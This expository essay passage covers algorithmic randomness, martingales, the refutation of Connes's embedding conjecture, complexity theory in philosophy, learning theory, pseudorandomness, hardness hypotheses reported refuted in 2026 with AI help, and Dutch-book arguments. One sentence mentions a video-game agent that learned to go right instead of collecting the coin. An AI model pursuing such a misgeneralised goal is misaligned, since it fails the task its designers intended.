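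It follows that no program can print a random sequence. If one could, then "select position n if the program's nth digit is 1" would be a computable rule, and it would select only 1s. We can therefore prove that random sequences exist but can't construct one. Church thought this was a drawback, though any stricter definition would have it too.

The computability condition turned a definition that no sequence satisfied into one that almost every sequence satisfies. An extra condition normally shrinks the set of acceptable answers, but this one enlarged it because it limited the gambler rather than the sequence. It also ruled out Copeland and Reichenbach's rival definition, which people had taken seriously, because that definition admits some sequences that a program can print. The condition's justification came from outside probability, from Church and Turing's work on David Hilbert's question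 of whether a mechanical procedure could separate mathematical truths from falsehoods.

### Betting strategies

Jean Ville, a French student who attended the same seminar, proved that for any countable set of selection rules, some sequence passes every test even though its proportion of 1s approaches 1/2 from above and never falls below it. With a fair coin, the proportion keeps crossing from one side of 1/2 to the other with probability one. Wald's recipe produces sequences whose proportion never falls below 1/2, because every group starts with a 1.

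In a thesis published in 1939, Ville proposed letting the gambler vary the stakes. A martingale, in his sense, is a betting strategy described by the capital m(x) that the gambler has after each finite string of results x. The bets are at even odds, so

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2,

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. The gambler can't go into debt, so m is never negative. The strategy beats a sequence if the capital grows without limit along it.

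For example, suppose you start with 1 and always stake half your capital, betting on 0 at odd-numbered tosses and on 1 at even-numbered ones. After the first toss you have m(0) = 1.5 or m(1) = 0.5, which average 1. If the first toss was 0, you then have m(01) = 2.25 or m(00) = 0.75, which average 1.5. On 010101… your capital grows by half at every toss and passes 3,300 after twenty. If half your guesses are wrong, each pair of one right and one wrong guess multiplies your capital by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so you eventually lose almost everything.

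A selection rule was enough to show that 010101… is not random, but showing this for Ville's sequences takes a martingale. Let D be the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. In Ville's sequences D is never negative, so a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes one unit on 1 at every toss always has 1 + D. Suppose D did not grow without limit. Then it would return infinitely often to some lowest value d. From some point on it would never go below d, so a 1 would follow every return to d. The computable rule "from that point on, select the toss after each return to d" would then select only 1s, and the sequence would fail Church's test. So if one of Ville's sequences passes Church's test, D grows without limit, and so does the gambler's capital. D grows too slowly to affect the limiting frequencies, because D/N still tends to zero.

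Wald and von Mises were not persuaded. At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, Wald protested that people who had criticised the theory for excluding some sequences were now complaining that it didn't exclude enough. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change the definition. That was a reasonable reply if he wanted only stable frequencies. But he had defended his second axiom as a ban on gambling systems, and Ville was right on those terms, because a strategy that varies the stakes is also a gambling system.

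### Martin-Löf's definition and Schnorr's objection

Martingales also need a restriction, because without one no infinite sequence would count as random. Ville showed that for any event of probability zero, some martingale wins whenever the event happens. Any single infinite sequence is such an event, so some martingale wins on it. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) remarks that Church could have defined randomness by computable martingales but probably didn't realise how important martingales were.

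In 1966, after a year in Moscow with Andrei Kolmogorov, the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf proposed the definition that most researchers now use. In measure theory, a set of sequences has probability zero if for every ε > 0 you can cover it with intervals whose total length is at most ε. An interval here contains all the sequences with a given beginning, and its length is the probability of that beginning. Martin-Löf called a set effectively null if a single algorithm, given any ε, produces such a cover. A sequence is random if it belongs to no effectively null set.

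The sequence 010101… isn't random, because an algorithm can cover it with an interval smaller than any given ε > 0. For ε = 1/1000, the algorithm can output the interval of sequences that start with 0101010101, which has length 1/1024. For a smaller ε, it can use a longer beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* describes a random sequence as one that computable significance tests don't reject. Martin-Löf also proved that there is a largest effectively null set, so a single universal test rejects every sequence that any other test rejects.

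Around 1970 the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr translated this definition back into betting terms. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no "lower semicomputable" martingale beats it. An algorithm can approximate the values of such a martingale from below, with a rising series of fractions, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximations are. Schnorr asked why an effective notion should require approximation from below and not from above. He thought Martin-Löf had allowed too many strategies and therefore accepted too few sequences as random.

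The difference is real. Schnorr proved that some sequences withstand every computable martingale and still fail Martin-Löf's test. He preferred a weaker definition, in which the total length of the cover has to equal ε exactly, so that the gambler knows how good the test is. Every sequence that withstands all computable martingales is random in this sense, but the converse is false. So mathematicians could agree on computability as the constraint and still disagree about what had to be computable. (Martingales come up again in logical induction, where the gamblers are traders with limited computing time.)

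### MIP∗ = RE and Connes's conjecture

Approximation from one side was also the key to a famous problem whose statement doesn't involve algorithms. The problem concerns von Neumann algebras, which are collections of operators that behave like matrices but may be infinite-dimensional. Some of these algebras have a trace, which corresponds to the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. In 1976 Alain Connes conjectured that if you multiply a few elements of such an algebra together in various orders, finite matrices can always reproduce the traces of the products as closely as you like.

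The first refutation used games. A referee sends one question to each of two cooperating players, who can't communicate, and decides from their answers whether they win. In the simplest example, each player receives a random bit and replies with a bit, and they win if their replies differ exactly when both received a 1. Players who don't share entangled quantum particles win at most 75% of the time. Players who do can win about 85% of the time.

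Physicists can model the separation between the players in two ways. In the first model, each player measures a separate finite-dimensional system. In the second, both measure one system of any size, but the order of their measurements makes no difference. Let v be the highest winning probability that players can approach in the separate model, and w the highest in the shared model. Every game has v ≤ w. Earlier work by Tobias Fritz and by Marius Junge and colleagues implies that v = w for every game if Connes's conjecture is true.

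Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, proved that this cannot be so. The argument runs as follows.

1. An algorithm can approximate v from below by trying strategies in higher and higher dimensions, with finer and finer precision, and keeping the best.
2. Another algorithm can approximate w from above by solving a series of optimisation problems whose answers fall towards w.
3. Ji and colleagues showed how to convert any program into a game for which v = 1 if the program eventually halts and v ≤ 1/2 if it runs forever.
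4. Suppose that v = w for every game. Given a program, build its game and run both algorithms side by side. If the program halts, the lower bound eventually rises above 1/2. If it never halts, the upper bound eventually falls below 1. In either case you find out which.
5. That procedure would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can. So v and w differ for some game, and Connes's conjecture is false.

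The third step takes up most of a paper of more than 200 pages. It is difficult because the referee has little time, while the program may run for any length of time before it halts. Ji and colleagues start with a sequence of games in which the nth tests whether the program halts within n steps. They then compress the games, so that the nth tests for halting within 2ⁿ steps but the referee still has little to do. A game that is a fixed point of this compression tests whether the program halts at all. The paper's title, "MIP∗ = RE", states the general result. RE is the class of problems for which an algorithm can confirm every "yes", and MIP∗ is the class that a fast referee can decide by questioning players who have unlimited computing power and share entanglement.

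In *MIPco=coRE* (2025), Lin proved the matching result for the shared model, where an algorithm can confirm every "no" instead. Bowen (2025) describes joint work with three colleagues that adapts the method to prove that some infinite random networks satisfy a basic symmetry condition but are not limits of finite ones.

In *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026) later refuted the conjecture without using the halting problem, by studying symmetries. In an infinite group, conjugation by one element can carry a subgroup into a proper part of itself. Matrices of a fixed size can't do this to an algebra, because the image has the same finite dimension as the original and so must be all of it. Alekseev and colleagues proved that for certain rigid groups, large matrices can't do it even approximately. An AI system running GPT-6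 Astra found the original proof in September 2026 from instructions that stated the problem but suggested no strategy. An OpenAI model had already used a related idea to construct a group that finite permutations can't approximate.

These methods soon led to small, explicit counterexamples. *An Explicit Polynomial Counterexample to Connes' Embedding Conjecture* (Wang and Zhi, 2026) gives a polynomial with 33 terms whose trace is at least 3/4 for suitably bounded matrices of any size, but equals −1 in one infinite-dimensional algebra. *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game* (Gao, Yu and Zhi, 2026) gives a game based on 1,417,152 equations, with a computer-checked proof. Players in the shared model can win this game every time, while players in the separate model can't get arbitrarily close to that. The proven difference may be as small as 2 to the power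 −2⁵⁰⁰⁰³, compared with at least 1/2 for the game that Ji and colleagues described.

The conjecture is therefore false for reasons unrelated to computers. Still, the first refutation came from computability, 44 years after Connes raised the question, and it also proved that no algorithm can estimate v for every game, which the counterexamples don't prove. The 2020 proof did not show whether a group could provide a counterexample, a question that Alekseev and colleagues answered.

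### Randomness and chance

A definition of randomness depends on deciding whether "computable" is a reasonable boundary, and on whether the defined property is what people meant by chance. Refuting Connes's conjecture required no judgment about the boundary, because the conjecture contradicts Turing's theorem.

Either chance or algorithmic randomness can occur without the other. As the philosopher Icard points out, a chance process may produce an object that isn't random. A fair coin is as likely to land 0101010101 as any other particular series of ten results. Conversely, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number as the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its text. Its binary digits are random in Martin-Löf's sense, although each one is mathematically determined. If chance is a property of the coin and the way it is tossed, no definition of a random sequence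 could be an account of chance. The definition matters more to frequentists, who identify chance with frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that frequentists such as von Mises introduced randomness so that perfectly regular series would not count as chancy.

Kolmogorov objected on more practical grounds that we only ever observe finitely many trials, and he thought limiting frequencies did nothing to justify applying probability theory to them. You can put a million zeros in front of an infinite random sequence and it will still be random. He proposed instead to call a finite string random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes this length by at most a constant, which matters little for very long strings but can exceed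 the length of a short one.

Church also considered a smaller class of rules, the "primitive recursive" ones, for which mathematicians can construct sequences that pass, and he thought the resulting definition worth studying too. The best argument for drawing the boundary at computability is that so many different definitions of it agree, which makes it a natural boundary for a mathematician. But Church's argument about roulette supports a narrower class of rules than his definition allows, since the definition includes systems whose next bet would take a billion years to calculate, and no player could use those.

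## Limits on computing time

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers often ask, as Alonzo Church did, whether an algorithm for a task exists but not how long it would take to run. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Aaronson thinks the gaps in these requirements are often large enough to count as differences in kind, like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

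The debate about the Turing Test shows why limits on computing time matter. The physicist Roger Penrose has used a theorem of Kurt Gödel to argue that no computer can do everything a human mathematician does. But conversations have limited length. If two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits, a finite table could pair every possible partial conversation with a suitable reply, and a program that looked up its replies would pass the test. The table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, but computability theory sets no limit on size. So anyone who thinks machines must fail has to claim that every program that passes needs an astronomical amount of time, memory or code. Nobody has proved this, and Aaronson doubts that anyone will in the foreseeable future.

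### Knowing a product before multiplying

Most people who know the rules of arithmetic don't know what 847 × 345 is until they multiply. Standard formal theories of knowledge can't represent this because they treat knowledge as closed under deduction, meaning that anyone who knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them. In these theories, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic already knows that the product is 292,215. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Treating knowledge as a bare list of sentences avoids the problem but doesn't explain how anyone comes to know the sentences on the list.

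Aaronson suggests starting with knowing how to do something. Someone who knows how to multiply has a method that answers any question of the form "what is a × b?" in a reasonable time. The school method takes nine single-digit multiplications and some adding for 847 × 345, and about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, you can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but might be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same information. The puzzle goes away if each question is treated as part of an infinite family, because people know a fast method for multiplying but nobody knows one for factoring on an ordinary computer.

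Even if abilities follow from one another as deductions do, an ideal agent could have every ability that follows from basic ones, such as adding and multiplying, and still be unable to do a great deal. In 1965 Alan Cobham found axioms that start from addition, multiplication and a few other simple functions, and allow you to combine functions and repeat them a limited number of times. These rules generate exactly the functions that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. They never generate exponentiation, because the result can have exponentially many digits.

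The proposal has trouble with single questions, because each belongs to many families of questions. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but easy if the number ends in 0, so whether you know that 432,150 is composite depends on what you notice about it. The proposal also has trouble with problems of a fixed size. Perfect chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time, which explains why nobody knows how to play it on every board. But on the usual 8 × 8 board it takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and any fixed number counts as polynomial.

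The same is true of 847 × 345. The theory separates multiplying from factoring, but it marks no difference between someone who has multiplied these two numbers and someone who hasn't. Aaronson accepts that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the original problem, and claims only to have found a limiting case, with ever longer questions, that we understand well. (Logical induction deals with single statements by giving them prices that efficient traders can't exploit.)

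### Whether a waterfall plays chess

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle have both used versions of the argument that almost any physical system computes almost anything. A waterfall takes each possible initial state to a different final state. We can label some of the initial states with chess positions, and label the final state that follows each one with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall turns positions into good moves. Nothing about the water makes these labels better than others, so Searle concludes that what a system computes depends on an observer's interpretation, and that a mind can't be just a computation.

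Aaronson argues that someone using the waterfall to win a chess game would need one procedure to translate the board into an initial state of the water and another to translate the final state into a move. But to write the second procedure, they would already have to know the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and uses about the same time and memory. A laptop is different, because someone who has never learned chess can type in the position and read off the move.

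Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty when they looked for the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. They wanted to call a problem "complete" for P if every other problem in P translates into it. If the translator may itself use polynomial time, this condition rules out almost nothing, because the translator can solve the original problem without using the other one. They therefore restrict the translator further, for example to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n. Aaronson would similarly require that the translation in claims about waterfalls use a method too weak to play chess by itself.

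If the conjecture is true, the laptop and the waterfall differ in a way that doesn't depend on the observer. That removes a premise of the waterfall argument, but it doesn't show that the laptop's computation means anything. Searle could accept everything Aaronson says about translation and still deny that a translation that takes little computation amounts to understanding.

### How many examples a learner needs

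David Hume asked why seeing 500 black ravens gives us any reason to expect the next one to be black. People often answer that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, but then they have to explain what "simple" means and why simple hypotheses tend to be true. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a setting in which learning from examples provably works.

The learner receives m examples, drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't need to know. An unknown rule f labels each example 0 or 1. The learner considers a finite class H of hypotheses, assumes that f is one of them (an assumption called realizability), and chooses any hypothesis that fits all the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this hypothesis will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of future examples, provided that

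m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a hypothesis whose error rate exceeds ε. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| hypotheses have an error rate this high, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). The bound on m makes this at most δ.

Suppose each hypothesis takes 100 bits to specify, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰ and ln|H| ≈ 69.3. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 10 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 740 examples. That is enough to rule out every bad hypothesis among some 10³⁰, with 99% confidence. With 200-bit hypotheses, it needs about 1,430. But if H contains every possible rule for labelling strings of 20 bits, the formula gives over 7 million examples, and only about a million such strings exist. A learner that rules out nothing in advance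 has no grounds for predicting the label of a string it hasn't seen.

Many scientific hypotheses have continuous parameters, which makes H infinite. A later version of the theorem replaces the size of H with its VC dimension, the largest number of points that hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. If each hypothesis assigns 1 to the points in some interval on a line and 0 to the rest, the VC dimension is 2. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

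In the theorem, a hypothesis is "simple" if it comes from a small class. The theorem doesn't explain why the true hypothesis should belong to the class we consider. It requires the same 740 examples for any class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, however absurd they are, as long as the true one is among them.

The bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time. But finding a hypothesis that fits takes time, and checking 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses one by one would take far too long. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that for some natural tasks, such as inferring certain grammars from correct and incorrect sentences, any fast method would also break widely used ciphers such as RSA. So a learner can have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to reach the conclusion. The usual statement of Hume's problem leaves out this limit.

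Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback is the assumption that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. That assumption suits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not a physicist predicting a new kind of phenomenon. It also sets aside the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of why we expect emeralds to stay green instead of turning blue on some future date, when all our observations fit both hypotheses. The video-game agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin ran into the same problem when the experimenters moved the coin.

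### Secrecy and pseudorandomness

Cryptographers have gained more from limiting computing time than philosophers have so far. In 1949 Claude Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted message doesn't change an attacker's probabilities for the original. You can achieve this with a random key as long as the message, by flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Shannon proved that a shorter key can't achieve it. Each key turns a given encrypted message back into at most one original, so if there are fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker who sees the encrypted message can rule out some originals. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore first share a gigabyte of key.

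Shannon's attacker has unlimited time. Later cryptographers limited the attacker to polynomial time and required only that it have a negligible advantage over guessing. By this definition, a 256-bit key may be enough to encrypt the whole gigabyte. An attacker could still try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and look for readable text, but at a billion billion keys a second this would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

To make a short key do the work of a long one, the two people use a pseudorandom generator G, a fast algorithm that stretches a random seed s of n bits into a longer string. It has to satisfy the following condition. Let r be a truly random string of the same length as G(s), and let D be any polynomial-time test that outputs 0 or 1. Then

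|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]|

must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every c as n grows. Suppose that an attacker could learn something about messages encrypted with G(s). The same attacker learns nothing when the key is r, so the attack would itself be a test that tells G(s) from r, and the definition says that no fast test can.

Pseudorandomness is therefore randomness relative to an observer with limited computing time. A generator that stretches 256 bits to 1,000 can produce at most one in 2⁷⁴⁴ of the strings of that length, and an observer with unlimited time could check whether a string is one of them. Von Mises would have rejected the output as too predictable, but exploiting that predictability would take a gambler far longer than a lifetime.

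As with Church's gamblers, limiting the adversary allowed answers that the older definition excluded. Shannon's theorem remains true, but it no longer determines how long a practical key has to be. The limit depends on physics, because a large quantum computer could break RSA in polynomial time. It also depends on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom generators exist. A proof that they do would also show that P ≠ NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A seed is easy to check, so if P = NP, a fast test could determine whether any seed produces a given string.

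### Worst cases and very large inputs

An algorithm's running time on the hardest inputs may be a poor guide to its running time on typical ones. Since 1947 planners have used George Dantzig's simplex algorithm to find, for example, the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with limited materials. The possible mixes form a many-sided solid, and the algorithm moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the profit at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a squashed cube in n dimensions on which Dantzig's version visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 products that is about 10¹⁵ corners, but in practice the algorithm usually finishes quickly.

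Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of this in 2001 with "smoothed analysis". In this analysis, an adversary chooses the worst input, and then every number in it receives a small random error of typical size σ. For one version of the simplex algorithm, they proved that the expected number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. Small errors usually turn the bad inputs into ones the algorithm can solve quickly, and real data contain errors. The model doesn't describe practice perfectly, since many real problems contain exact zeros, which have no error.

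Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, because a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless. P ≠ NP alone is not known to imply that such problems exist.

### Hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Theorists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they assume that a few problems are hard and derive the hardness of others. The theorist Lance Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow thought that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, such as the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis and, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), released a proof of the conjecture.

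The exponential-time hypotheses concern satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of the n variables meets every condition. In k-SAT, each condition has k parts. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The other two assumptions that were disproved concern everyday tasks with well-known polynomial algorithms. In the table, C is a constant, and the new running times omit smaller factors.

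| Assumption | What it said | What replaced it | Arguments that lose support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps | An algorithm that takes 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps | That finding k mutual friends in a large network takes roughly as long as trying every group of k |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | For every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT needs more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps | The same algorithm, which works for every fixed k | That comparing two texts letter by letter, to count the edits between them, needs about n² steps |
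| 3SUM hypothesis | No algorithm can tell in n^(2−ε) steps whether three of n numbers add up to zero | An algorithm with exponent 1.9992 | That geometric problems, such as finding three points on a line, need about n² steps |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | No algorithm can find the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in n^(3−ε) steps | An algorithm with exponent 2.9995 | That a family of related network problems needs about n³ steps |

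Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, and an internal Claude model found its core without human input. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the other two hypotheses by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an Anthropic model had produced.

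None of this makes computers noticeably faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the better version of OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Even if C were 1, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until n reached 2²⁵⁶. An exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the running time on a million numbers, if the constant factors are equal. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the satisfiability algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use.

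The refutations matter more for arguments that used the assumptions as premises. An argument that a problem is hard if a hypothesis is true gives no reason to think the problem is hard once the hypothesis is refuted, though the problem may still be hard. Sometimes the conclusion is also false. Theorists had shown that certain network problems are equivalent to finding all shortest paths, so a faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for the others. Those problems now have faster algorithms too.

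Weaker assumptions can still be used. The new algorithm doesn't help solve the travelling salesman problem faster, because rewriting it as a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables. Computational Complexity explains that fast enough algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for every c > 0, and the new result is far from that. Aaronson's arguments still hold because they require only a gap between polynomial time and something much longer, but an argument that a task must take quadratic time, and not slightly less, no longer holds.

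The refutations do weaken one kind of evidence. People believed these hypotheses largely because many capable researchers had failed to refute them, and they often give the same reason for believing that P ≠ NP. But there is better evidence for P ≠ NP. Theorists have found fast algorithms for many problems and proved many others NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. As Aaronson pointed out in 2011, nobody has done both for the same problem, which would be a strange coincidence if P = NP. This pattern never supported the exponential-time hypotheses, since an algorithm can beat 2^(cn) steps and still take far longer than polynomial time.

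### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 AI systems also proved a limit that needs no hardness assumption. The determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, the permanent is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one entry from each row without using any column twice. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, but the minus signs allow so many cancellations that a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps.

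In 1979 Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial by adding and multiplying variables and constants, and it may reuse intermediate results. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) defines VP as, roughly, the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations. VNP contains the sums of exponentially many values of polynomials in VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, a bound that eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. OpenAI released a proof on the same day with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3.

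This theorem rules out every small circuit of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of, but it is a statement about large n. If c were 1, the bound would exceed n³ only for matrices with more than 130 million rows, and n¹⁰ only beyond 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is far above the bound.

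The theorem doesn't settle whether P = NP. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, and has to produce the right polynomial for all inputs. An ordinary program can also inspect the bits of a number and take different steps depending on their values, so it might have shortcuts that no algebraic circuit has.

P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no person or machine will prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. One reader objected that people might once have said the same about the best way to stack spheres, a problem mathematicians eventually solved. Even a proof might change little in practice. P could equal NP but only through algorithms too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing programs still solved nearly every case people care about.

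## Relevance to decisions

Researchers in some fields have required that any difference between two answers to a question affect somebody's choices, and have considered the question faulty if it doesn't. They took this requirement from the study of gambling and economic choice. Its best-known use is in probability theory, where it replaced "what is probability?" with "at what price would you bet?". Mathematicians, by contrast, want a proof that P ≠ NP even though it would probably not lead any bank to change its ciphers, because banks already act as if P ≠ NP.

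### Prices for bets

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes described probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, which people perceive directly and often can't express as a number. The mathematician Frank Ramsey replied in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that he could not perceive any such relation. He proposed measuring a belief by what a person would do because of it. To adapt one of his examples, suppose you are at a crossroads and favour one of the two roads, and someone in a nearby field could tell you which is correct. A wrong turn would delay you by an hour. If you would take up to six minutes to go and ask, but no more, you are acting as if you had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so your degree of belief in your road is 0.9.

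Bets are a simpler test of how strongly you believe something. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. If you would buy it at any price up to 70p and sell it at any price above that, your degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Ramsey saw that this only works if every pound matters equally to you, so he first worked out how to measure what a person values. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who reached similar ideas independently, worked directly with the prices, and in 1937 he set out which lists of prices are acceptable.

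Suppose you set prices for tickets that pay £1 if they win, and a bookmaker can buy them from you or sell them to you at those prices. For a football match, you price a home win at 50p, an away win at 30p and "somebody wins" at 70p. The bookmaker sells you the first two tickets for 80p and buys the third from you for 70p. If either team wins, you collect £1 on one ticket and pay out £1 on another. If they draw, no ticket pays. Either way, you lose 10p. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to you but together certain to lose you money.

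If you had priced the third ticket at 80p, no Dutch book would have been possible. If we treat your prices as probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero, and so does any combination of bets. No combination can therefore lose money in every outcome. De Finetti proved that this holds for any finite list of events. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem, your prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they fit some probability measure.

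The theorem rules out every list of prices that breaks the laws of probability, but it allows any list that obeys them, however strange. If two doctors look at the same scan and one prices a bet on a diagnosis at 5p and the other at 95p, both can avoid a Dutch book. De Finetti accepted this because he thought probability was nothing more than such prices. Keynes had wanted to know how strongly evidence such as the scan supports a conclusion such as the diagnosis, and we can't work that out from the prices alone.

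### Statistics as choice under loss

Abraham Wald, who had repaired von Mises's definition of a random sequence, made a similar change to statistics. From 1939 he treated a statistical method as a rule for turning data into actions, and judged it by the losses it leads to. Take a factory that has to ship or scrap each batch of its product. Shipping a bad batch costs 10 and scrapping a good one costs 2. A test light turns red for 80% of bad batches and 10% of good ones. There are four simple rules:

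| Rule | Average loss on good batches | Average loss on bad batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | 0 | 10 |
| Scrap everything | 2 | 0 |
| Scrap if the light is red | 0.2 | 2 |
| Ship if the light is red | 1.8 | 8 |

The third rule does better than the fourth on both kinds of batch, so it "dominates" the fourth, and we can reject the fourth without knowing how common bad batches are. None of the other three dominates another, because which one is best depends on the proportion of bad batches. Shipping everything is best if fewer than about 2.4% are bad, scrapping everything is best if more than about 47% are bad, and following the light is best in between.

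Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. In finite problems like this one, a rule is undominated exactly when it minimises the average loss for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. So a manager who follows the light acts as if the chance of a bad batch were somewhere between 2.4% and 47%, even if they refuse to state a probability. The theorem doesn't determine the probabilities, and it requires the losses as an input. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1955 that scientists publish results for uses they can't foresee, so they often have no losses to put in.

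### Prudence and logic

A Dutch book seems to give you a practical reason to change your betting prices rather than evidence that your beliefs are wrong. If no bookmaker is around, you lose nothing. You might refuse to bet on a friend's death at any price, even though you have some opinion about how likely it is. Ramsey may not have intended to rely much on this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned the threat of a sure loss only in passing, and people still disagree about what he intended to show. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

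In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen tried to remove money from the argument. If you are more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, he thinks you have made much the same mistake as someone who believes it will rain but disbelieves that it will rain or snow. In his view, the bookmaker only makes the inconsistency visible. That answers the worry about prudence, but the argument now needs the further premise that your beliefs commit you to regarding certain prices as fair. Pointing to lost money can't refute someone who denies that premise.

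In 1967 Ian Hacking objected that the argument also requires people to know every logical truth. 1591 equals 43 × 37, so a ticket that pays £1 if 1591 is prime will never pay. If you buy it for 20p, you are certain to lose 20p, and the theorem puts you in the same position as the person with inconsistent football prices. But you may not have found the factors, and a bookmaker who also hasn't found them has no reason to think the ticket is worthless. Hacking suggested that a possibility should count as open until the person knows that it isn't. This is more realistic, but the prices then only have to respect the logical relations the person has noticed.

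### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga drew attention in 2000 to a puzzle that people have tried to settle with bets. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed tails? Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders answer 2/3, because two thirds of wakings follow tails if the experiment is repeated many times. (Their name comes from the 1/3 left for heads.)

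Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay x for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed tails. After heads she loses x once, and after tails she gains 1 − x twice. Her average gain is

½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she breaks even at x = 2/3. If the experimenters settle only one ticket per experiment, her average gain is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, and she breaks even at 1/2. Both sides can accept this arithmetic. A halfer can pay up to 2/3 in the first case on the ground that a ticket bought after tails pays twice.

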